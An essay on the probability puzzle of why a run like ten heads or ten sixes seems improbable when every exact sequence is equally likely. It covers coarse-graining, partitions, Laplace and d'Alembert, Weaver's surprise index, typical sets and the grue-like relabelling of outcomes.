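# Coarse-graining and special outcomes in probability: why a run of identical results looks unlikely

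## What is the puzzle about a run of identical results?

Coarse-graining means describing a result only by the group it falls in. For example, a board-game player coarse-grains a roll of two dice by keeping only the total. Coarse-graining matters in probability theory partly because the usual answer to an old puzzle depends on it. If someone rolls a die ten times and gets ten sixes, most onlookers will suspect a trick. Yet with a fair die, ten sixes are exactly as probable as any other particular sequence of ten rolls (1 in 60,466,176), including the jumbled sequences that nobody would find suspicious. Mathematicians and philosophers have argued since at least the early nineteenth century about why the sixes look so much less likely, and whether they should.

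Coin tosses raise the same puzzle with smaller numbers. Ten tosses can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of heads and tails, including HHHHHHHHHH and HHTHTTHTTH.

### Three claims that do not fit together

Each of these claims seems true:

1. If the coin is fair, every exact sequence of ten tosses is equally probable.
2. Improbable results should surprise us.
3. Ten heads surprise us and HHTHTTHTTH does not, and both reactions are reasonable.

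The fair model assumes that tosses are independent and that both faces are equally likely. Every exact sequence of ten tosses therefore has the same probability, (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024. For ten rolls of a die, the probability is (1/6)¹⁰. West Texas A&M University's *How does a coin know to land heads half of the time?* (2025) explains that six heads in a row are exactly as probable as six tosses that strictly alternate between heads and tails, because earlier tosses don't affect later ones.

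The link between improbability and surprise is close to common sense, and there is a related idea in mathematics. Andrei Kolmogorov gave probability theory its modern axioms in 1933. In the English edition of that work, *Foundations of the Theory of Probability*, Kolmogorov (1950) offered a rule for applying the theory to real experiments. If an event has a very small probability, one can be practically certain that it will not occur in a single trial. Surprise seems the right response when an event occurs that a person was practically certain would not.

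Hardly anyone doubts that people react differently to the two sequences. In the dialogue in *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (2016), a speaker sees nothing suspicious in one outcome of 41 tosses but would suspect cheating if every toss except the last came up heads. The speaker had predicted neither outcome, and each has a probability of 2⁻⁴¹, about 1 in 2.2 trillion.

If improbable results should surprise us, then HHTHTTHTTH should surprise us as much as ten heads in a row, because the two sequences are equally improbable. Changing the threshold for "improbable" does not help, since equal probabilities fall on the same side of any threshold. *Ideas Behind Kolmogorov Complexity and Related Kolmogorov's Ideas about The Physical Impossibility of Large Integers* describes the same problem for 100 tosses. A physicist who wants to count 100 heads in a row as impossible might declare that no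 event with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ or less can happen. But this rule also excludes every other sequence of 100 tosses, and tossing a coin 100 times always produces some sequence. The paper connects the problem with the philosopher Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, in which a reasonable person should not expect any given ticket to win a big lottery, although some people do win.

Kolmogorov warned that even if each of a very large number of statements is practically reliable, it does not follow that all of them are true. A person can therefore be practically certain that any given one of the 60,466,176 sequences of ten die rolls will not come up, without concluding that no sequence will come up. This removes the contradiction but does not explain why some sequences are more surprising than others, because the warning applies equally to all of them.

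### Which claim to give up

In *Justification, Normalcy and Randomness* (2025), the philosopher Martin Smith asks what someone may justifiably believe before 100 fair coins are tossed, and sorts the possible responses into three stances. He connects this question to surprise through a principle he mentions but does not commit to, that an event should surprise us if and only if we had justification for believing it would not occur.

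On the "lavish" stance, one may believe of any given sequence that it will not come up. This follows if a high enough probability is all a justified belief needs, since each sequence has a probability of 1 − 1/2¹⁰⁰ of not appearing. But it also means that we should be surprised no matter what happens. On the "austere" stance, one may not rule out any sequence, including 100 heads, and nothing that fair coins do should surprise us. On the "differential" stance, which keeps the first impressions, one may rule out 100 heads but not a nondescript sequence.

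Smith tentatively prefers the austere stance. He had already taken the same view of surprise in *Why Throwing 92 Heads in a Row Is Not Surprising* (2017), which starts from the opening scene of Tom Stoppard's play *Rosencrantz and Guildenstern Are Dead*, where the title characters bet on coin throws and see 92 heads in a row. Guildenstern considers several unsettling explanations, then seems to reach the conclusion Smith shares, that the run is not surprising because each coin was as likely to land heads as tails.

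This position is hard to accept. More than 90% of all sequences of 100 tosses contain between 42 and 58 heads, yet a person who cannot rule out 100 heads cannot justifiably believe that the number of heads will fall in that range, only that it very probably will. Smith admits that the same problem might arise for readings from thermometers and weighing scales, whose random errors behave much like coin tosses.

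His case against the differential stance uses a lottery. The organisers pick the winner by tossing 100 fair coins, with one ticket for each possible sequence. Smith's ticket has a sequence with 59 heads, and his friend Bruce's has one with 58. If Smith may believe that there will be no more than 58 heads, he may believe that his ticket will lose, while Bruce's might still win. It would then make sense for Smith to pay Bruce to swap tickets, which is absurd because both tickets have the same chance of winning. I find this convincing as an argument about belief.

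The argument applies to surprise only given the principle that surprise depends on what one had justification for believing beforehand. Someone could reject that principle and hold that ten heads in a row are surprising for some other reason.

The usual candidate for that other reason is the probability of a larger set of sequences that includes this one. The reason cannot be the probability of the exact sequence.

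### Outcomes, events and cells

Two tosses of a coin have four possible outcomes: HH, HT, TH and TT. An outcome is one fully specified result of a trial, and all the outcomes together make up the sample space. An event is a set of outcomes. Kolmogorov uses this example and picks out the event of a repetition, which consists of HH and TT.

A model assigns probabilities to events, so "the probability of HH" is shorthand for the probability of {HH}, the event whose only member is HH. The fair model gives each single-outcome event a probability of 1/4, so a repetition, {HH, TT}, has a probability of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. The event space is the collection of events to which a model assigns probabilities. Four outcomes can form 16 sets, counting the empty set and the whole sample space, and the event space usually contains all of them. Kolmogorov's axioms allow a smaller event space, provided that it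 includes the whole sample space and that combining or subtracting its members always gives another member. For example, it can contain only the empty set, {HH, TT}, {HT, TH} and the whole sample space. A model with only those four events can give a repetition a probability of 1/2 while leaving the probability of HH alone undefined.

A partition divides the sample space into groups, called cells, that do not overlap and together cover the whole space. Kolmogorov used the word "experiment" for finding out which cell a result falls in. A partition is like a question, with the cells as its possible answers.

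| Question | Cells | Probabilities under the fair model |
|---|---|---|
| What was the exact sequence? | {HH}, {HT}, {TH}, {TT} | 1/4 each |
| How many heads were there? | {HH}, {HT, TH}, {TT} | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 |
| Did the coin land the same way twice? | {HH, TT}, {HT, TH} | 1/2 each |
| How did the first toss land? | {HH, HT}, {TH, TT} | 1/2 each |

Reporting only "one head" from two tosses coarse-grains the result, since the order of the tosses can't be recovered from the report. Physicists call the fully detailed description, here the exact sequence, a microstate. A macrostate is a group of microstates that share a summary feature, such as the number of heads. "One head" is a macrostate containing two microstates, HT and TH. "Two heads" contains only HH, and "ten sixes" in ten rolls also contains only one sequence, so in both cases it is easy to switch from the microstate to the macrostate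 without noticing.

What counts as full detail depends on the model. *From the universe to subsystems* (2016) points out that "heads" is itself a very coarse description, since it ignores the coin's exact position and orientation, as well as its atoms. *Typicality in the foundations of statistical physics and Born's rule* (2019) treats tossing as a physical process in which the initial positions and momenta determine every result. A function maps that initial state to a 1 or a 0 for each toss. Textbooks call such a function a random variable, and it coarse-grains the physics even before we count the heads. The exact sequence of results is detailed enough for the puzzle about runs.

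Although the four outcomes of two tosses are equally likely, the cells of a partition of them need not be. Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), describes how the mathematician Jean d'Alembert made a mistake about this when finding the probability of at least one head in two tosses. A player who gets heads on the first toss need not toss again, so d'Alembert counted three cases: heads, tails followed by heads, and two tails. He took them to be equally possible and got 2/3. But the first case is a cell containing two outcomes, HH and HT, so it has a probability of 1/2, while each of the others has a probability of 1/4. The correct answer is therefore 3/4.

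### Independence and the gambler's fallacy

Two tosses are independent if, for each pair of results, the probability of getting both is the product of their separate probabilities. For longer sequences, the product rule has to hold for every combination of results, not just for pairs of tosses. Kolmogorov gives an example from Sergei Bernstein, adapted here to coins. Suppose you toss two fair coins and then place a third by hand, heads up if the first two match and tails up if they differ. Any two of the three coins are independent, but all three together are not, because the probability of three heads is 1/4 instead of 1/8, and HHT cannot occur. Treating all sequences as equally probable is therefore a strong assumption about the whole process.

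Under that assumption, nine sixes in a row do not affect the tenth roll. The probability of nine sixes is 1 in 10,077,696 and that of ten is 1 in 60,466,176. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the probability of a six after nine sixes, which is 1/6, the same as on any other roll. Nine sixes followed by a two are exactly as probable as ten sixes.

The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a run of identical results makes the same result less likely next time. At the Monte Carlo casino on 18 August 1913, a roulette ball landed on black 26 times in a row, and gamblers lost millions of francs betting that red was due. Laplace had described the error a century earlier. He saw crowds bet on numbers that had not come up for a long time in the lottery of France, and he knew men who wanted a son and grew anxious at each report of a boy's birth, as if it left fewer boys to be born that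 month. He thought people make this error because they go back in their minds to the start of the series. Ten heads in a row are very improbable before the first toss, and after nine heads the gambler still applies that small probability to the tenth toss.

The gambler's reasoning would be sound for an urn with a limited stock of balls, where each white ball drawn and not replaced leaves a larger share of black ones. Laplace thought that nine heads from a coin, if they are evidence about the next toss at all, are evidence for another head, because they suggest that the coin favours heads. But that inference drops the assumption that the coin is fair, which the gambler claims to keep.

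Someone who avoids the gambler's fallacy can still find a run of identical results puzzling, because the fallacy is a mistake about the next result and the puzzle is about a finished sequence whose probability everybody agrees on. If tails became more likely after each head, ten heads would be less probable than a mixed sequence, and there would be little left to explain. Laplace mentions philosophers who believed something similar about twenty heads in a row, and he replies that they must suppose past tosses influence future ones.

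### Comparing groups

Laplace argues that regular sequences are rarer only because there are fewer of them. People sort the possible results into classes, he says, and call a result extraordinary when its class is very small. The philosopher Marc Lange gave much the same answer in 2008 on AskPhilosophers, a site for readers' questions. He said that twenty heads are less likely than ten heads and ten tails in some order or other, but exactly as likely as ten heads and ten tails in one particular order. On this view, the improbability that surprises us is that of a group of sequences, and the all-heads group contains only one sequence.

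The answer assumes the groups without justifying them. Laplace compares two draws, each with a probability of one in a million. Drawing the only white ball from an urn of a million seems extraordinary, while drawing number 475813 from an urn of a million numbered balls seems ordinary, because nobody has sorted the numbers into classes. If we put 475813 in one class and the other 999,999 numbers in another, the second draw also becomes extraordinary by Laplace's own definition. Smith observes that the same can be done with coins. Painting a yellow dot on one side of each coin can turn a nondescript sequence of heads and tails into an unbroken row of yellow dots. The hard question is what justifies sorting outcomes by heads or by sixes.

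## How does grouping outcomes make one result look less likely than another?

Suppose one person rolls ten sixes and another rolls 3, 1, 6, 2, 4, 4, 1, 5, 3, 2. If the dice are fair, each exact sequence has a probability of 1 in 60,466,176, however the outcomes are grouped. But when we group outcomes, we compare the probabilities of the groups containing these sequences instead of the probabilities of the sequences themselves. Since all sequences are equally probable, a group's probability is the number of sequences in it divided by 60,466,176, and groups can differ enormously in size.

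### Ten rolls sorted in several ways

An observer who records only the number of sixes sorts the sequences into eleven cells. Only one sequence has ten sixes, but 10 × 5⁹ = 19,531,250 sequences have exactly one, because the six can come on any of the ten rolls and each of the other nine can show any of five faces. The probability of exactly one six is about 0.32, the highest for any number of sixes. The mixed sequence above contains one six, so its cell is almost 20 million times as probable as the cell for ten sixes.

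Another observer might record how often each face came up. The mixed sequence has two each of the faces 1 to 4, one five and one six. Ten different objects can appear in 10! = 3,628,800 orders. Swapping two identical faces changes nothing, so we divide by 2 for each of the four pairs, which leaves 226,800 sequences with those totals. No other set of totals covers more sequences, but this one still has a probability of only about 0.004, because all the possible sequences are spread over 3,003 sets of totals.

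| What the observer records | Number of cells | Sequences in the cell with ten sixes | Sequences in the cell with 3162441532 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sequence | 60,466,176 | 1 | 1 |
| Total for each face | 3,003 | 1 | 226,800 |
| Number of sixes | 11 | 1 | 19,531,250 |
| Whether all the faces are the same | 2 | 6 | 60,466,170 |
| Whether the sum of the rolls is even | 2 | 30,233,088 | 30,233,088 |
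| Whether there was exactly one six | 2 | 40,934,926 | 19,531,250 |

In the fourth row, ten sixes share a cell with ten ones, ten twos and so on, and that cell has a probability of 1 in 10,077,696. The last two rows show that grouping doesn't always make ten sixes look unlikely. If the observer records only whether the sum is even, the two sequences are in equally probable cells. Ten sixes are in the more probable cell if the observer records only whether there was exactly one six.

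Redish's *Probability* teaches physics students the same arithmetic with coins. Ten tosses are more likely to give five heads than ten because 252 of the 1,024 possible sequences have five heads and only one has ten. Redish notes that this explanation assumes we care only about the totals. An observer may define a macrostate in any way, Redish says, and one of the more "contrived" possibilities is the number of 1s in a handful of dice. The number of sixes is the same kind of summary.

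### A cell is never less probable than an outcome inside it

It is tempting to say that ten sixes are improbable because they form a group of one, as if putting them in a small group had lowered their probability. Grouping cannot do that. Let x be an outcome and C the cell that contains it. The cell consists of x together with whatever else is in it, and these two parts do not overlap, so

P(C) = P({x}) + P(C without x).

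Probabilities are never negative, so P(C) is at least as large as P({x}). The two are equal only if the rest of the cell has probability zero, as it does when the cell contains only x. For the same reason, a merged cell is at least as probable as each of the cells that form it.

When the observer counts sixes instead of recording the exact sequence, the probability of ten sixes stays at 1 in 60,466,176. The probability given for the mixed sequence rises to 0.32 because it now covers every sequence with the same number of sixes. That rise accounts for the whole gap between the two probabilities.

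This makes the usual answer to the puzzle more precise. Both exact sequences are extremely improbable, and anyone who predicted either one would almost certainly be wrong. But most observers forget the exact rolls in the mixed sequence and remember only "a jumble with one six in it", which is a probable event. The summary "ten sixes" specifies every roll, so it is as improbable as the exact sequence.

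Someone offered the same prize for rolling ten sixes or exactly one six in ten rolls should bet on exactly one six. But if the choice is between ten sixes and 3162441532 in that exact order, there is no reason to prefer either. People who still feel that ten sixes is the worse bet are probably comparing one exact sequence with a whole group of sequences.

### Treating unequal cells as equal

Grouping outcomes does not determine how probable each group is. D'Alembert overlooked this in his 1754 *Encyclopédie* article *Croix ou Pile*, where he counted three cases for two coin tosses and took them to be equally possible. He reasoned the same way about three tosses, counting four cases and putting the odds of at least one head at 3 to 1 instead of the standard 7 to 1.

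D'Alembert's three cases for two tosses form a valid partition, and he was wrong only about their probabilities. Cut the Knot's *d'Alembert's Misstep* points out that his method would give heads on the first toss a probability of 1/3 if the rules allowed two tosses and 1/4 if they allowed three, although the first toss is the same in both games.

In *Gageure* (1757), d'Alembert reported an objection from Necker, a Genevan professor of mathematics. Necker accepted that the list of three cases was complete but denied that the cases were equally possible. He imagined a die with three faces, A, B and C, and a player who throws it until A appears. Within four throws there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 ways for the game to end with an A and 16 ways for A not to appear. With n throws there are 2ⁿ − 1 ways to win and 2ⁿ ways to lose. If all these cases were equally possible, a bet on A would fall short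 of even odds however many throws the player had. The true probability of getting an A within four throws is 1 − (2/3)⁴, or about 0.80.

The objection should have settled the matter. D'Alembert conceded that it deserved attention but still found it hard to explain how the odds for two tosses could be 3 to 1 when only two cases win.

The same mistake of treating groups as equally likely would, with dice, give each of the eleven possible numbers of sixes a probability of 1/11, making ten sixes as probable as one. So the usual answer to the puzzle needs both a grouping and probabilities for the outcomes. The fair model gives those probabilities, and adding them up within each group gives the group's correct probability, whatever grouping is used.

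### Laplace's small classes

In *Doubts and Questions on the Calculus of Probabilities* (1767), d'Alembert granted that 100 tails in a row are "mathematically" as possible as any particular mixed sequence. But he denied that they are equally possible "physically", because he thought it contrary to nature for the same effect to happen so many times in succession. He drew the gambler's conclusion that one should bet on heads after three tails. He also admitted that he could not say by what law the probability of a run shrinks as it gets longer.

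In the essay, D'Alembert challenged the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who had calculated odds of more than 1,400,000 to 1 against the planets' orbits lying so close to a single plane by chance, and had concluded that something caused the arrangement. D'Alembert compared the orbits to five throws of a seventeen-faced die, where any particular sequence has a probability of 1 in 17⁵, or 1 in 1,419,857. He asked why Bernoulli would look for a cause if the same face came up five times, but not if the throws were 3, 7, 1 and two more unrelated numbers.

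Counting the sequences gives at least part of a reply. Only 17 of them show one face five times, while 742,560, slightly more than half, show five different faces. A result like "3, 7, 1 and two more unrelated numbers" is common even though each instance of it is rare. D'Alembert had noticed a real difference between runs and mixtures, and he looked for it in the behaviour of the die or coin. Laplace found it in the number of sequences of each kind. (He had a separate argument about causes.)

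In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace defines an extraordinary event as one whose class contains few results. Counting results works for a fair coin, because they are all equally probable, but it fails for a coin that lands heads 99.9% of the time. A hundred heads would be one sequence among 2¹⁰⁰, but its probability would be about 0.90, and nobody who knew about the bias would find it extraordinary. When results are not equally probable, an extraordinary event has to be defined as one whose class has a small probability.

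A small probability is not enough to make a result extraordinary, as Laplace's two urns show. The first holds a million numbered balls. Comparing them one by one puts each number in its own class, so the class containing 475813 is no smaller than any other. In the second urn, the white ball is also in a class of one, but drawing it is extraordinary only because the other class contains 999,999 black balls.

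### Weaver's surprise index

Bunescu and Uduehi (2022), in *Distribution-Based Measures of Surprise for Creative Language*, recount the mathematician Warren Weaver's example of a bridge hand. A shuffled pack can yield more than 635 billion different hands of thirteen cards, all equally probable, so every deal produces an extremely improbable hand, yet hardly anyone is surprised. Weaver concluded that a result is surprising when its probability is small compared with those of the alternatives, and in 1948 he expressed this comparison as a number.

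His surprise index for a result i is

Sᵢ = (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …) / pᵢ,

where the p's are the probabilities of all the possible results. The top line is an average. Result 1 happens with probability p₁, and when it happens, something with probability p₁ has happened, so it contributes p₁ × p₁, and likewise for the others. The index therefore divides the average probability of whatever happens by the probability of what did happen. A value well above 1 means that the result was much less probable than results of this trial usually are. If all the results are equally probable, as *A surprising result about surprise index* explains, the index is exactly 1 however many of them there are.

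For Laplace's urns, the index is 1 for ball number 475813 and 999,998 for the white ball.

The index for ten heads in ten tosses depends on whether the outcomes are exact sequences or head counts. Among exact sequences it is 1, because all 1,024 are equally probable. Among head counts, the numerator of the index is the probability that two people who each toss ten coins get the same number of heads. If the second person then turns over all ten of their coins, the twenty coins show ten heads in total exactly when the two original counts were equal. Turning over a fair coin leaves heads and tails equally likely, so the probability is the number of ways to choose ten coins out of twenty, 184,756, divided by 2²⁰, which is about 0.176. Dividing this by 1/1024, the probability of ten heads, gives an index of about 180, compared with 0.72 for five heads.

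Weaver spent hours looking for general formulas for the sums he needed, including those for counts of heads, but could not find them. He called the problem "a dreadfully sticky mess", although the fair coin is an easy case.

If we record only whether all ten tosses matched, ten heads and ten tails fall in the same cell. The cell's probability is 2/1024, twice that of ten heads alone, yet the index rises to 510 because the only alternative is now almost certain. The same ten tosses score 1, 180 or 510 depending on how we group the outcomes. For ten sixes, the index is 1 if we record the exact sequence and about 14.6 million if we record only the number of sixes. Weaver's formula is a good way to compare results within a partition, but we have to choose the partition first.

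Bunescu and Uduehi ran into this problem when measuring how surprising a word is from the probabilities that a language model assigns to the words that might appear in its place. After "an infestation of", a reader strongly expects a pest. But many words name pests, so no single one is very probable, and measures that compare individual words can miss how odd "Congressmen" is in that position. Bunescu and Uduehi instead grouped all the words above a chosen probability and compared the actual word with the group. This comparison reflects the reader's strong expectation of a pest, which is hidden when each pest is treated as a separate outcome.

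### The most probable sequence that almost never happens

The probability of an exact sequence is a poor guide to how surprising it looks. With a fair coin, all sequences of the same length are equally probable. With a biased coin, their probabilities differ, but a more probable sequence can still look more surprising. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, because heads is more probable on every toss. Its probability is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. A particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails would look less surprising, but its probability is 0.9⁹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰, which is about 3.5 billion times smaller.

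But there are about 17.3 trillion sequences with 90 heads, and their combined probability is about 0.13, nearly 5,000 times that of 100 heads. The most probable sequence almost never appears because there are so many less probable ones. *Typical Sets*, a lesson on random sampling, does the same calculation for a success rate of 80%. The probability of 100 successes in 100 trials is then about 2 in 10 billion, while the probability of exactly 80 is about 0.10.

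*The Source Coding Theorem* (MacKay, 2003) prints fifteen random samples from a source equivalent to the 90% coin, in which the number of heads ranges from 84 to 93. Anyone who knew the coin would find these results ordinary and would be surprised by 100 heads, even though the all-heads sequence is more probable than any of the fifteen exact sequences printed.

Weaver's index gives absurd results if we apply it to exact sequences of this coin's flips. It is about 316,000 for any sequence with 90 heads and about 0.00009 for one with 100 heads. It gives sensible results if we apply it to the number of heads instead, with about 0.7 for 90 heads and more than 3,500 for 100.

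Information theorists call the ordinary results of such a coin its typical set. The idea builds on Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which proved that long sequences from a random source fall into two classes. One class has a negligible total probability. All the sequences in the other have nearly the same value of log(1/P) per symbol, where P is the probability of the sequence. That value is the source's entropy, the average of log(1/p) for one toss, where p is the probability of the toss's result. For the 90% coin, it is about 0.469 using base-2 logarithms.

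To define a typical set exactly, we choose a tolerance β and include every sequence of N tosses for which log₂(1/P)/N is within β of the entropy. One of MacKay's examples uses β = 0.29 and N = 100. The typical set then contains every sequence with between 81 and 99 heads. These make up only about one in seven billion of all possible sequences, but their total probability is about 0.998. The sequence of 100 heads is excluded because its value of log₂(1/P)/N is 0.152, too far below the entropy of 0.469. The value is the same for a run of heads of any length, so longer runs are excluded too.

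The members of a typical set can differ greatly in probability. MacKay warns against calling them roughly equally probable, as people sometimes do. In the set just described, a sequence with 99 heads is about 10¹⁷ times as probable as one with 81. Their probabilities are close only in the sense that their logarithms, divided by the number of tosses, differ by less than 2β.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed a version of Weaver's index in 1956 that uses the same quantities. According to Bunescu and Uduehi, Good thought Weaver's choice of average was somewhat arbitrary, and one of the alternatives he favoured subtracts the average of log(1/P) from its value for the actual result. A sequence with 90 heads from the 90% coin scores about 0 on this index, an improvement on the 316,000 it scores on Weaver's. But 100 heads score about −32, lower than any other sequence, so this index also makes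 the run the least surprising result. The typical set leaves out the run because it excludes sequences that are too probable as well as too improbable.

With this definition, typical sets can't explain why ten heads from a fair coin look special. Every sequence of N fair tosses has a probability of 2⁻ᴺ, so log₂(1/P)/N is exactly 1, which is also the entropy of a fair coin. Every sequence is therefore typical, including ten heads and a million heads. A stricter definition requires the proportion of heads in a typical sequence to be close to the probability of heads. With a small enough tolerance, it excludes ten heads from a fair coin, but only because it groups the sequences by their number of heads to begin with.

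## Is any way of grouping outcomes the right one?

Lange (2008) was right that twenty heads are less likely than ten heads and ten tails in some order. But this comparison groups sequences by their number of heads, which doesn't always match how suspicious they look. Twenty tosses that strictly alternate (HTHTHT and so on) have ten heads, the most probable number, yet anyone who saw them would suspect a trick. XYZ Homework's *Coin Flipping* compares two sequences of thirty tosses, one with ten heads followed by twenty tails and the other with ten heads scattered among twenty tails. Both are among the 30,045,015 sequences with ten heads, so the number of heads can't explain why the first looks arranged.

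Counting runs, or unbroken stretches of the same result, would explain why the first sequence looks odd. It has two runs and the second has twelve. Only 58 of the roughly 1.07 billion sequences of thirty tosses have exactly two runs, while more than 69 million have twelve. But we chose to count runs only because the first sequence already looked odd. XYZ Homework tells students to ask how many ways "this type of sequence" can appear, and someone has to define the type before they can count the ways.

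### One sequence against the rest

We can make any sequence of tosses extraordinary by putting it in a cell of its own, as with Laplace's ball number 475813. If we put HHTHTTHTTH in one cell and the other 1,023 sequences of ten tosses in another, ten heads becomes an ordinary member of the larger cell. We can do the same for each of the 1,024 sequences, so being alone in a cell can't by itself make an outcome special.

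Lange describes a lottery of 10,000 tickets in which number 1729 wins. That result was very improbable if the lottery was fair and very probable if someone had fixed it for 1729. Lange says we should still not conclude that someone fixed it, unless we had reason for suspicion before the draw. If the person running the lottery owned ticket 1729, the same result might be strong evidence of cheating. Ownership does not change the size of the cell or its probability in a fair lottery.

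We can't avoid choosing a partition by considering all of them at once, because that treats every outcome the same. For example, there are 15 ways to partition the four outcomes of two coin tosses, and each outcome, including HH, is alone in its cell in five of them.

Satosi Watanabe proved a related result in 1969, now known as the ugly duckling theorem. Ten heads seem more like nine heads and a tail than like ten tails. Suppose we measure likeness by counting the events that include both sequences or neither. For any two different sequences, a quarter of all events include both, a quarter include only the first, a quarter include only the second and a quarter include neither. The count is therefore always half of all events, so by this measure ten heads are no more like nine heads and a tail than like ten tails. To get a different answer, we have to give some events more weight than others.

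### Matches and misses

We can choose any sequence and count how many tosses match it, and this count is as regular as counting heads. Counting heads is therefore not unique in applying the same test to every toss, though that is why it seems more principled than dividing outcomes into "this sequence" and "the rest", which looks silly because it is built around a single result.

Suppose we call a toss a "match" if it agrees with HHTHTTHTTH at that position, and a "miss" if it doesn't. HHTHTTHTTH is then ten matches in a row. A run of ten heads has matches on tosses 1, 2, 4, 7 and 10 and misses on the other five. In the table, M stands for a match and X for a miss.

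| Sequence | Matches and misses | Probability of its head count | Probability of its match count |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHHHHHHHHH | MMXMXXMXXM | 1/1024 | 252/1024 |
| HHTHTTHTTH | MMMMMMMMMM | 252/1024 | 1/1024 |

The relabelling preserves every probability. The face that counts as a match on a given toss has a probability of 1/2, and matches on different tosses are independent because the tosses are. Matches and misses therefore follow the fair model just as heads and tails do. Any calculation that singles out ten heads using only the fair model can be redone with matches and misses to single out HHTHTTHTTH. For example, Weaver's surprise index is about 180 for ten heads and 0.72 for HHTHTTHTTH if we count heads, and the two values swap if we count matches.

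Dice rolls can also be relabelled. The mixed sequence 3162441532 becomes ten sixes if we add 3, 5, 0, 4, 2, 2, 5, 1, 3 and 4 to its successive rolls, starting again at 1 after 6. Adding the same numbers to ten real sixes gives 3564225134, which contains exactly one six. An observer who counts sixes after this adjustment puts ten real sixes in a cell with a probability of 0.32, and the mixed sequence in a cell of its own.

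The symmetry holds only because the coin is fair. With a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, a match has probability 0.9 on five of the tosses and 0.1 on the other five. Someone who suspects that kind of bias has a reason to count heads instead of matches, but the suspicion is not part of the fair model.

"Match" may still seem like a cheat, because it means heads on some tosses and tails on others. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented a similar word, "grue". A thing examined before some future time t is grue if it is green, and any other thing is grue if it is blue. "Bleen" is the same with the colours swapped. All emeralds examined so far are both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" implies that those not examined before t are green, while "all emeralds are grue" implies that they are blue.

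Goodman answered the objection that only grue's definition mentions a time by arguing that someone who starts with grue and bleen has to mention the time to define green: a thing examined before t is green if it is grue, and any other thing is green if it is bleen. In the same way, someone who starts with matches and misses has to define heads as a match on tosses 1, 2, 4, 7 and 10 and a miss on the others.

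Norton (2006) argues in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New* that when two descriptions are perfectly symmetrical, only facts outside both of them can show that they describe different things. Such facts are easy to find for real emeralds, because gems of the same type generally share physical properties such as colour, but not properties like grue.

Norton also imagines a world without such facts. Each emerald is carved in the shape of a left or right hand and sits in its own isolated space. No glove can travel between the spaces to test whether two emeralds have the same handedness, and there is no fact about whether they do. The fair model of ten tosses resembles this world. It gives each toss two equally probable results, but none of its probabilities depend on whether heads on the third toss is the same face as heads on the seventh.

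Each head in a run shows the same face of the coin, and this physical fact breaks the symmetry between heads and matches, but it is a weak reason for counting heads. If we toss ten separate coins, we can make the matches physical too, using the yellow dots from Smith's example. If we paint a dot on the heads side of coins 1, 2, 4, 7 and 10 and on the tails side of the rest, HHTHTTHTTH becomes a row of ten dots. That row would be as suspicious as ten heads if someone painted the dots before the toss. It would mean nothing if they looked at the coins after the toss and painted whichever sides were showing, even though the dots would be just as physical.

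### Can a sequence fail to be an event?

Ape in the coat (2023) argued in *Anthropical Paradoxes are Paradoxes of Probability Theory*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, that certain puzzles about observers are really puzzles about probability. The next post in the series, from January 2024, discussed ten heads and proposed that someone who sees HHTHTTHTTH has normally not observed an improbable event.

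The argument starts with an imagined device that can pick any real number between 0 and 1. Each exact number would have a probability of zero, so every result would seem impossible. But real devices print a limited number of digits, and a thermometer shows a temperature only to within some error, so we observe an interval, which has a positive probability. Ape in the coat thinks attention limits what we observe in a similar way.

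For two tosses, the post uses a small event space in which {HH, TT} is an event but {HH} is not. An observer with this event space who sees HH has observed only a repetition, which has a probability of 1/2. With ten tosses, an observer who watches only for unbroken runs has one event containing the all-heads and all-tails sequences, with a probability of 1/512, and another containing every other sequence. If this observer sees HHTHTTHTTH, they have observed the second event, which was almost certain to happen. An observer who decides beforehand to watch only for HHTHTTHTTH has a different event space, in which that sequence is the rare event and ten heads is part of the common one.

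This goes further than ordinary coarse-graining, which leaves the exact sequence among the events and merely reports a larger one.

One commenter objected that people who watch a series of tosses surely want to talk about each toss. For two tosses, "the first was heads" is {HH, HT} and "the second was heads" is {HH, TH}. An event space must contain the overlap of any two of its events, so one with both of these must also contain {HH}. An event space that has such events for each of ten tosses must likewise contain each of the 1,024 exact sequences as a separate event.

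Ape in the coat replied that people can use several models at once, such as one for the whole series and another for the current toss, and can switch to a new model as each result comes in. I don't think this makes the proposal work. Someone who watched all ten tosses and remembers them has the answers to ten questions, which together identify the exact sequence. The proposal better fits someone who glanced at the coins and remembers only a jumble.

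Another commenter pointed out that people have to take in the actual result before they can check whether it is the sequence they were watching for. The author agreed, but distinguished taking in an outcome from observing an event. On this account, the mind registers the sequence and then finds the event it belongs to. But then the observer does know the exact sequence, and calling it "not an event" means only that it isn't the kind of answer they were looking for. This makes the proposal hard to distinguish from ordinary coarse-graining.

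A commenter raised a third objection, based on a different account of surprise. Someone who keeps getting heads becomes more surprised with each toss, although heads and tails were equally probable every time. The commenter argued that each head makes it harder to go on assuming that the coin is fair, while HHTHTTHHTTHT doesn't threaten any assumption that people actually hold. Ape in the coat considered this the same theory in different words, because evidence counts against an assumption to the extent that the assumption made that evidence improbable.

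That reply fails if we consider exact sequences, since the fair model makes HHTHTTHHTTHT just as improbable as twelve heads. The author answered that exact sequences are the wrong events to consider, and that only the twelve heads are improbable in the observer's coarser event space. This is true, but someone has to choose that event space. The author accepts that there could be creatures who are surprised by HHTHTTHTTH and untroubled by ten heads. They would be surprised just as rarely as we are, and nothing in probability theory would show that they were wrong. When the commenter asked which event spaces people use and why, the author said that this was beyond the scope of the post. So the proposal describes what follows from paying attention to runs without justifying the choice to do so.

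### Equal probabilities and reported cells

People often confuse choosing which groups of outcomes should get equal probabilities with choosing which group to report as what happened. D'Alembert made a mistake about the first choice when he gave three unequally likely cases a probability of one third each. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace calls judging how possible the different cases are "one of the most delicate points" in the theory of chance. But experiments can help us judge this. If we toss two coins many times, we get exactly one head in about half of the trials, not a third.

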